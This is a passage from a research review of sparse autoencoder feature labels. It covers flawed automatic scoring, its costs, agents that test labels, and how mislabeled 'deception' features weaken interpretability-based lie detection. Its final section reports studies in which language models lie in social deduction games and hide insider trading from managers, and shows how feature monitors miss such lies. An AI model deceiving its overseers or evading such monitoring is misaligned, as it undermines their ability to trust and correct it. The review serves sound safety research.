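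Even an output label can depend on context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature they tested from Gemma 2 2B's activations on many prompts and compared the changes in the model's token scores. Few features had a consistent effect across prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word promotes a different word in each prompt. Someone who steered it in only one prompt might label it with the word it promoted there, just as someone who saw examples from only a narrow corpus might label a feature "song titles".

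Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature in that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. It is a direction that combines a part that tracks a concept but has no influence on the output with a part that influences the output but is normally dormant. Copying activations along this direction from one prompt to another changes the answer, but through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use.

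A correct label can also look wrong if the model has other features that can do the same job, because removing the labeled feature then changes little. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues found no single neuron whose replacement changed the answer as expected. Researchers can look for such backups by suppressing several features at once, but this also changes the activations more. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features together garbled 5 of 24 answers to ordinary requests, while suppressing one of them at the same strength garbled none of 30. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the single feature more strongly, to match the overall size of the change, 3 of 24 answers were garbled, which is too close to 5 to show that the other two features were backups.

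## Audits of automatic labels and their scores

Anyone can look up a feature's label on Neuronpedia, and often a score for the label, without running a test. A low score can have three causes. The label may be wrong and need rewriting. The feature may be incoherent, in which case rewriting won't help much, because even an accurate label will describe a jumble or a concept with arbitrary gaps. Or the scoring may be flawed, because the result depends on something other than how well the label fits. All three problems can also occur when the score is high.

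### Features from untrained networks

One way to check a score is to apply it where there should be little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
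- the model as it was before any training
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers each time a token occurred, so nothing in its input identified the token

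For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with model size.

A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find features for single words. One of these features was active on "tasks" and another on "small". These are easy to label because the word itself predicts nearly every activation. The labeling model can still get them wrong, though. It described a feature for "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different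 tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and also had high-scoring labels.

Several researchers objected that the result reflected the scoring more than the features. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes Leo Gao's bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Another participant points out that the paper's sample features from random networks were active on single tokens. The discussion also cites an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on a one-layer network with random weights and could interpret only its single-token features.

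Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in untrained ones. Their result doesn't show that the labels are wrong, since "the word *tasks*" could correctly describe a feature even in an untrained network. But simple features are common in trained models too. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that many features in a widely used GPT-2 autoencoder mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. A good average may therefore come largely from the features that are easiest to label.

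*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related control on trained models, in which part of the autoencoder is fixed at random values or kept near them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic labeling, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. However, in two of the three versions, training could still adjust the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. One of those two also let each feature's direction move away from its random starting point, down to a cosine similarity of 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction that moves that far can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction.

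### Scoring without reading the label

A label's score should at least depend on the label. In fuzzing, the scoring model judges marked tokens. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can get nearly all the answers right while ignoring both the label and the words of the text.

The clearest case is a set of 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. A typical run has 20 active texts and five inactive ones, each 17 tokens long. The pipeline cuts each active text so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, and marks the strongly activating tokens. The ninth token is therefore nearly always marked in active texts, but rarely in inactive ones. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the label, gives a fuzzing score of 0.979. The language models that read the labels scored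 0.838. Inactive texts also have more marks (3.6 on average, against 1.9), so counting marks alone gives a score of 0.969.

Chen found similar shortcuts in other pipelines. The last row of the table gives correlations and the others fuzzing scores.

| Scores affected | Rule that ignores the label | Score of the rule | Score of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | yes if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
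| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | yes or no by the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing with current Delphi code | yes if one particular token has no mark | 0.978 | not measured |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | active in the first five texts only | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma row is based on only 27 runs for 12 features. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks in inactive texts were instead in random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 on the GPT-2 runs. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

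OpenAI's data list each neuron's five top-activating texts first, though GPT-4 wasn't given that order. A rule based only on which texts are active, with no information about which tokens are, still beat GPT-4's simulation. A simulation can therefore get a respectable score without any ability to predict which tokens activate the neuron. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids the fuzzing shortcuts because it scores labels by detection on unmarked texts.

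Chen found that 10 of Delphi's 50 test texts for each feature had already been given to the labeling model.

Chen tested whether language models use the shortcuts by giving three of them the few texts where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each model got 14 or 15 of its 16 texts right. This is some evidence that the models were reading the label, though the number of marks may still have influenced them. A small model trained on such data can clearly learn from its structure, since without any labels it reached 83% of the score it achieved with them.

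The labels do contain information about the features. For 49 features, Chen cut new passages from web text at random positions, which removes the clue about the ninth token, and had Jev, a commercial model, simulate the activations from the labels. The simulated and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored texts, but those texts also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive examples. The features' scores fell in roughly the same order on both sets of texts (a rank correlation of 0.73).

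So far, the shortcuts give more reason to doubt the absolute scores than the ranking of features. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is less impressive given that a rule that doesn't use the label scores 0.98. Chen recommends publishing the result of the best such rule beside every score.

### Steady averages and unsteady features

Average scores are repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's automatic-labeling test five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. However, the test couldn't reliably distinguish autoencoders that differed in a single training setting. Chanin also couldn't check the test against known answers, because artificial data with known features contain no language for a label to describe.

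A single feature's score is much less dependable than the mean score. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora. But when they drew a new random set of examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were also unstable when only the wording of the label changed, with a reliability of 0.24 for one model and 0.27 for the other. If a researcher chooses a feature because its label has a high score, the choice is probably due partly to luck.

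### One label for many features

An accurate label may not distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labeled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

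McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Identifying one of N features takes log₂ N bits. If nₐ features share the label a, a person who knows the label still needs, on average,

remaining bits = Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Take a dictionary of eight features, so that identifying one takes 3 bits. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have "she", one has "Hebrew text" and one has "errors in code". A reader who sees "plural nouns" needs 2 more bits to pick out the feature, one who sees "she" needs 1, and the other two labels leave no doubt. The average is

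(4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits

The labels therefore supply 1.75 of the 3 bits. For the 722 real features, identifying a feature takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The features with the same label often differed noticeably. In their notes, the researchers described one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages, but the short labels left out these differences.

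Detection scores don't penalize a label for fitting several similar features, because they compare texts that activate a feature with random texts that don't. "Plural nouns" might score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes testing a label on two similar features. The scoring model would read one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, then decide which better fits the first feature's label. If the label describes both equally well, the model should be right about half the time. McCann hasn't yet run this test.

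The figure of 2.85 bits may not apply to other dictionaries. Many of the labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so a random sample of features would probably share fewer labels. More than half of the reused labels also occurred in more than one layer, and researchers usually know a feature's layer, so they could often tell apart some of the features that share a label. On the other hand, McCann counts only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive as these hand-written ones, but doesn't test this.

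### Generated text against natural text

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, rate each label on both newly written texts and texts from a corpus. For the first rating, called clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label. If P is the probability that one of these activates the feature more than a random corpus text does, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is 0 if the generated texts are no different from random ones and 1 if they are completely separate.

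For the other two ratings, a language model judges whether corpus texts with various levels of activation fit the label. Responsiveness applies the same formula to the texts that fit and those that don't. Purity measures how far the strongest activations are confined to texts that fit. (FADE also includes a steering test.)

One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high because the corpus texts that activate the feature do contain the word. This combination is typical of a label that is too broad, and the generated texts reveal its misses. High clarity with low purity suggests that a feature responds to other things besides the labeled property, and the corpus texts then reveal the false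 alarms.

Puri and colleagues applied these ratings to labels for 1,000 randomly chosen features in each of two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with new ones from an improved version of the same procedure.

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | about 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| New | about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
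| Neuronpedia | about 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| New | about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Neuronpedia's labels scored lowest on clarity, so many were close to the right subject but not precise enough for someone to write a text that activates the feature. New labels raised all three ratings, so at least part of the problem was the old labels rather than the features. The comparison somewhat favors the new labels, because Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine the instructions for writing them.

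Low clarity can also be caused by the feature rather than the label. Tian and colleagues found features that fail to activate on texts closely resembling their own examples. To distinguish the two causes, a researcher can generate texts from the feature's examples as well as from its label. If only the texts based on the examples activate the feature, the label is more likely to be the cause.

Many of these problems would not have shown up in the usual scores. From a set of labels in Llama 3.1 8B, Puri and colleagues selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These labels were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average in purity.

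### Experts comparing features in pairs

None of these studies directly counts wrong labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes an interface in which experts examine features and decide whether the label or the feature is at fault. For each feature, the interface showed activating examples from across the activation range, labels from three language models, and the labels' scores. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B.

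The experts began with pairs of features that had similar directions. One expert compared a feature that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another that was active only on "state". The comparison showed that the first feature covers words starting with "sta" except "state", much like the "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short". Neither feature looks faulty on its own. A reader of the first would see various words starting with "sta" and have no reason to notice that one is missing, and the natural label for the second, "the word *state*", is accurate. A better label for the first feature could mention the exception, but the boundary between the two features would still be arbitrary.

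The experts then judged individual features, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest of the dictionary. The table gives the range across the three experts.

| Verdict | What is at fault | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | nothing | 45–51% |
| The labels omit a shared spelling pattern or context | label | 5–9% |
| The examples have no common pattern | feature | 43–46% |
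| Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | feature | under 0.4% |

These percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features and the classifier supplied the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had judged more slowly with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Averaged over the categories, the experts' verdicts had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. Still, all three experts found far more incoherent features than bad labels. If they are right, better labeling would fix only a small part of the problem in this dictionary.

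The scores alone did not identify most of the features that lack a common pattern. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only fixed score thresholds, they classified 58% of the reference features without a common pattern as well explained and only 10% as incoherent. When they included the experts' judgments, they recognized 67–87% as incoherent.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, proposes a more direct way to distinguish a bad label from a feature that is hard to interpret, which is to score the feature's interpretability without writing a label. A feature that does well on such a test but has a low-scoring label probably needs a new label.

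Some of the features the experts called incoherent may have a pattern that is hard to see in examples, like the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experts saw 20 fixed examples per feature and could not try other inputs. One expert asked for a text box where they could enter their own text and see whether the feature activates.

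## The cost of labels and the use of automated experimenters

An expert could use a text box to test features one at a time, but a dictionary can contain millions of them. A single pass over a corpus provides top-activating examples for every feature, while a set of controlled stimuli is often useful for only one. Language models can now do much of the writing and checking of stimuli, so the choice between the methods depends partly on the resources each one requires.

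### What a label costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that running its pipeline on 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from dropping simulation, which needed about 24,000 input tokens to score a label on five texts, while detection and fuzzing needed fewer than 800.

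The table converts published estimates to a cost per million features. The 2024 figures are from EleutherAI, and the 2025 figures are from Paulo and colleagues. For 2026, the price of a label alone is from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, and the price of a label with its evaluation is from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*.

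| Task | Model doing the work | Year | Cost per million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | GPT-4o mini | 2024 | $160 |
| Label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | $3,400 |
| Label | Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | $200 |
| Detection score, 100 texts | Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | $5,880 |
| Fuzzing score, 100 texts | Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | $6,760 |
| Simulation score, 100 texts | Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | $36,000–187,000 |
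| Label | GPT-4o mini | 2026 | $200 |
| Label and evaluation | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 2026 | $23,500 |

By the 2025 figures, checking a label with both detection and fuzzing costs about 63 times as much as writing it. The $200 for labels may be a little low. At the token price implied by the scoring costs, the 40 snippets in each labeling prompt would alone cost about $440 per million features, which is still very cheap.

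Paulo and colleagues also tried a score that costs only $500 per million features. A small network turns the label and the test texts into lists of numbers, and the score measures whether the label is closer to the active texts than to the inactive ones. The score agreed poorly with people's ratings of 81 labels (a rank correlation of 0.32). Fuzzing agreed best, at 0.69, while the far more expensive simulation reached 0.60.

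Labeling with a small model costs about the same in 2026 as it did in 2024, but newer, larger models cost much more and may not produce much better labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than those from Llama, although the researchers had not adapted their prompts to Claude.

### What a test costs

Ma and colleagues ran their tests of supposed reasoning features on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). Selecting 100 candidates and inserting their cue words into ordinary text took about one hour. Having Gemini 3 Pro try to refute up to 20 of them took about two. If the time grows in proportion to the number of features, a million features would need

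1,000,000 / 100 × 1 hour = 10,000 GPU hours for insertion

1,000,000 / 20 × 2 hours = 100,000 GPU hours for refutation

At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, that is $20,000 and $200,000, plus Gemini's fees.

Assuming proportional growth probably overstates the GPU time for refutation. With at most ten new texts per round and ten rounds per feature, 20 features produce no more than 2,000 short texts. The insertion test used 400,000 altered passages (500 for each of eight methods on each of 100 features) and still took half as long as refutation. The GPU must have been idle for most of the refutation while Gemini ran, and it could have handled many features at once. The fees for Gemini would then be the main expense.

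Insertion takes a lot of compute because each feature has its own cue words and so needs its own 4,000 altered passages, or about 256,000 tokens. A million features would need 256 billion tokens, whereas Paulo and colleagues collected examples for a whole dictionary from 10 million tokens.

One set of stimuli can be used for many features, however. Karne wrote one set of 3,600 texts in English, Russian and Serbian, and a single pass through the model recorded how every feature responded to them. The main expense was native speakers, who each received $125–200 for checking 200 sentence pairs. With two speakers for each of the three languages, the total was $750–1,200, or about $1.40–2.20 for each of the 555 features in the test at layer 53. The real cost per feature was lower, because Karne used the same texts at other layers and on other models.

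Expert judgment costs about as much. Kim and colleagues paid interpretability researchers $70 an hour, and each researcher judged 85 to 106 features in about two hours, which comes to $1.30–1.65 per feature. More thorough work costs far more. For one curve neuron in InceptionV1, a researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand. That step alone would cost about $155 at ten seconds per patch and $70 an hour.

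### Agents that experiment on images

An agent is a language model that can run other programs and use the results to choose its next step. Researchers have built agents that test labels much as a person would, by forming a hypothesis, making stimuli, measuring the feature's response and revising the hypothesis.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an early automated experimenter built on GPT-4V, a model that accepts images. MAIA writes short programs that can retrieve the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response to any of them. It often starts with the top-activating images. To test a hypothesis about bow ties, for instance, it can generate one picture of a pet wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one.

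MAIA was less accurate on average when it used only the top-activating images or only synthetic ones than when it used both. It did best when it started from the top-activating images and then tested its hypotheses on synthetic ones. Rust and Movshon recommended the same order for studying neurons in higher visual areas.

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons so that they could compare labels with a known answer. One kind responded to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true description and chose the closer of two labels. They chose MAIA's label over one from an older method, which uses only top-activating images, 73% of the time. They chose labels from human experts, who had the same tools as MAIA, over the older method's labels 83% of the time. They chose MAIA's labels over the experts' labels 53% of the time.

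MAIA could also help with confounds. The researchers trained a network to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually had its own kind of background. MAIA experimented on 50 neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 was 83.7% accurate on pictures that paired the breeds with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When a standard statistical method used the original biased pictures to choose 22 neurons, accuracy was 75.7%.

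MAIA still needed supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, it could get descriptions of the results from a new instance of GPT-4V that had not been given the hypothesis. The image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, so the researchers told MAIA to request a replacement instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. Replacement is more reliable, but it adds one thing while removing another.

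Later work has kept the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can write its experiments more freely and build on earlier ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA itself, with models small enough to run locally, and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds.

### Agents that experiment on text

For language-model features, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a loop in which GPT-5 plays every role:

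1. It reads a feature's ten top-activating examples and proposes four possible labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature strongly.
3. The model under study processes the text, and the system records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the label, rejects it, rewrites it or tries another text. When every label has been settled or the turns run out, it combines the accepted ones into a final description.

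Neuronpedia labeled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". Texts with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all, and the final label was limited to "can't". Another feature was labeled as locks that coordinate parallel computer programs. The tests confirmed that it responded to such code in several programming languages but not to a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

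Han and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with SAGE's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. In the first test, a language model wrote new sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to more than half the maximum in the top examples. The average success rate was 30% for Neuronpedia's labels and 59% for SAGE's. In the second test, a form of simulation on corpus text, the gap was smaller, with average correlations of 0.64 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.71 for SAGE's.

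The first test favors SAGE because it closely resembles the one SAGE uses to accept a label. It also counts only misses, so a label that names just one of a feature's triggers can score very well. But the correlation on corpus text rose slightly, and it would probably have fallen if the labels had only become too narrow. SAGE's labels do seem better, though about 40% of the sentences written from them still failed.

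SAGE used about 26,500 tokens per turn. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando is much cheaper. It tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises the label up to four times. With GPT-4o mini, this cost $0.0061 per feature, or $6,100 per million. That is about 34 times the cost of a single label, and it took three minutes instead of seven seconds. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a cost of $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4. The same projection gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the measured cost, so the GPT-5.4 figure may also be too low.

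Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the original label against the four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates don't show that testing improved the labels, because a revision would come first 80% of the time if the five labels were ranked at random.

Individual cases are more convincing. One original label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but did not mention that it responds to informal French. All four revised labels mentioned French.

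*SAEExplainer* trains the labeling model on feedback from activations to avoid experimenting on every feature. Most of the computation then happens once, during training.

### An agent, Delphi and human experts

The most informative comparison is by Parkhamchuk and Payne, who began by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. They judged 19 labels (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature's effect on the output explained it better, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong.

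Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these faults, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could write texts that should or shouldn't activate a feature, make pairs of texts that differed in one element, look for counterexamples and steer the model. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or $390,000 to $1.7 million per million features, which is similar to the cost of the experts' verdicts in Kim and colleagues' study. For 27 features, they compared the agent's labels with Delphi's and with those of human experts, who could also test texts and steer the model.

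| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including an embedding score | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

One feature gives reason to doubt the table's apparent result that experiments are a waste of money and expertise does harm. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so the broader label should lose points only on inactive texts containing "thus far" or "to date", and a random set would contain very few of these. Most of the 38-point gap must come from the scoring model's trouble applying a more complicated label.

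The agent's behavior also suggests that the scores were a poor target. On one feature, it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording the label to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because discovering a feature's effect on the output did not improve the detection or fuzzing score. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

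The agent forgot early findings during long investigations and sometimes replaced a correct label with a worse one. A stronger model might do better. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many features have no accurate one-sentence description, which would limit how well any method can score. In support, they note that the best score for each feature averaged 92% when a single token accounted for at least half of the feature's activation, and 77% when no token accounted for a tenth. But each group had only five features, and a scoring model might also apply labels less accurately when the pattern depends on context.

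The comparison gives stronger evidence that the scores are flawed than that the agent is. It doesn't establish that the agent's or the experts' labels were more accurate, because the researchers judged quality by their own criteria and the experts wrote their labels to meet them. SAGE's results suggest that an advantage might appear on newly written sentences, where its labels gained far more than on corpus text. A fairer test would be to write new texts from all three sets of labels, have people check that the texts fit the labels, and count the misses and false alarms.

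### Testing only the labels that matter

Researchers rarely need a tested label for every feature. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed labeling every feature cheaply and using agents only where cheap methods disagree. A similar approach is to test only the labels a claim depends on. Suppose a claim depends on 100 features in a dictionary of a million. The table uses the prices above, again with $2 per GPU hour.

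| Step | Features | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write labels from activating examples | 1,000,000 | $200 |
| Have an agent test and revise the labels | 100 | $39–170 |
| Insert cue words into ordinary text | 100 | $2 |
| Have a language model try to refute the labels | 100 | $20, plus its fees |
| Have people check six counterexamples per feature | 100 | $375–600 |

The total is about $640–990 plus the language model's fees. The largest item is the human checking, which Ma and colleagues left out. The last row is based on what Karne's native speakers cost, but people who can judge whether a text contains reasoning might charge more.

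The saving depends on picking the right 100 features. If a relevant feature's cheap label is wrong, a search of the labels for a word such as "apology" will miss it, and the feature will never be tested. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* avoids this by choosing features for their estimated influence on the model's output before labeling any. An average prompt activated features 4,188 times in one small model and 5,190 times in another. Labeling and evaluating all of those would cost about $98 and $122 per prompt. The method keeps at most 100, which costs $2.35.

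If the claim is about what a feature detects, a researcher can instead pick candidates by comparing activations on texts with and without the property, as Ma and colleagues did. This kind of search returns many poor candidates. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando looked for features of Semitic languages, the search returned 3,394 candidates, of which a language model kept six after screening. Candidates that pass screening may still respond to a confound, so they need the later tests too.

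It also makes sense to test some features at random, to find out how far to trust the labels that nobody tests. If a share p of n randomly chosen labels is inadequate, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 19 of 50 labels are inadequate, the estimated share is 38% with a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true share could be from about 25% to 51%. With 400 labels, the margin would be about 5 points. Running an agent on 400 features would cost $156–680 at Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices.

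## How labeling errors enter safety claims

Labels such as "deception" are among the most important to test because researchers use features with these labels as evidence about a model's honesty. Usually, a language model first reads a feature's top-activating examples and labels it "deception". A researcher later finds the feature by searching the labels for that word, puts the model being studied in a situation where it might deceive some, and either measures the feature's activation or steers with it. A paper or a developer's safety report then cites the result as evidence about the model.

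The table shows what an error in the original label does at each later step.

| Step | The feature misses some deception | The feature has false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the labels | The search returns a feature for only one kind of deception | The search returns a feature for something else, such as news about fraud |
| Reading the activation | Lies look like honest answers | Honest answers look like lies |
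| Suppressing the feature | The model keeps lying, and its lies seem impossible to control | The model's behavior changes for another reason, and the change looks like honesty |
| Citing the result | The model seems more honest than it is | The model seems less honest than it is |

A "deception" label is prone to both errors because a text about deception, such as a newspaper report on a fraud trial, can be truthful, and a deceptive text may never mention deception. For example, "I was at home all evening" is a lie only if the speaker was out. Ordinary text rarely reveals whether the writer is lying, so the examples behind a "deception" label are likely to be texts about deception. The label may describe those examples correctly even if the feature is inactive when the model itself lies.

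### How much an inactive feature proves

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that a feature labeled "deception" is active on 30% of the deceptive answers and 2% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it is active on 30 of the 100 deceptive ones and 18 of the 900 honest ones. It is inactive on the other 952, of which 70 are deceptive. The probability that an answer is deceptive, given that the feature is inactive, is therefore

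(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 7.4%

The probability was 10% before anyone looked at the feature, so the result is hardly reassuring. If the feature had been active on 95% of the deceptive answers, the probability would have fallen to about 0.6%. The label is the same in both cases, and top-activating examples can't show which case applies because they leave out the deceptive answers on which the feature was inactive.

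An active feature is more informative in this example, since 30 of the 48 answers that activate it are deceptive (62.5%). That share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the feature were active on 20% of honest answers, only 30 of 210 activations (14%) would come from deceptive ones. The share also depends on how common deception is. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive and the original activation rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of activations would come from deceptive answers.

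Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help, because misses often have a common cause. A feature that responds to lies in English but not in Serbian could be inactive on 20 Serbian lies as easily as on one. If misses were independent, each with a 70% chance, the chance of 20 in a row would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%.

### Lies in *The Secret Agenda*

In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues looked for deception features that stay inactive during lies. They adapted a board game in which one player, the Fascist Leader, wins by getting elected while hiding their role. They wrote a transcript of five rounds and gave the model the leader's role. In the sixth round, the other players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and it has to give a speech. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties,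 all six models tested also lied.

For Gemma 2, the researchers searched public labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". They found features including "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech", but these were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The results were similar for examples from earlier work in which a model acting as a stock trader hid its insider trading from its managers.

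They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features from a dictionary that the company Goodfire describes in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. When the model was the slug leader, it kept claiming to be a snail, whether they turned the feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool was able to change what the model said.

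There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Strengthening "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. Strengthening "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. A search for labels about honesty would not have found that feature.

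The evidence has several weaknesses:

- DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 games per model, which is too few to estimate how often most of the models lie.
- The prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win". The researchers acknowledge that this prevents any conclusion about spontaneous deception. A model that follows the instruction may also be playing a part, and a feature for sincere lying could reasonably be inactive.
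- They read the features in Gemma and steered the ones in Llama. The Llama features could have been active during the lies, and the Gemma features might have worked for steering.
- Some of the silent features were poor candidates. "Misinformation in news contexts", for example, has little to do with a party game.

The paper also reports a success with unlabeled features. The researchers gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't make it, or refused. Plots of the activations showed separate clusters for trading and refusing, which the paper describes as separating deceptive from compliant responses. But a model can trade illegally without lying about it, and refusing is not the same as being honest. The features that differed most between the two groups concerned quantities in structured data, securities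 regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They may only have distinguished responses that contain a trade from those that don't.

The study is therefore good evidence against choosing a lie detector by searching labels for "deception". Because it tested only features whose labels suggested deception, it is much weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders have no feature for lying.

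### Impostors and crewmates

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, selected features by their activations instead. They took questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They picked the features whose activations differed most between the two instructions, then tested them on a text version of the game Among Us. In each game, two impostors try to kill the five crewmates without getting caught, and the crewmates try to vote the impostors out.

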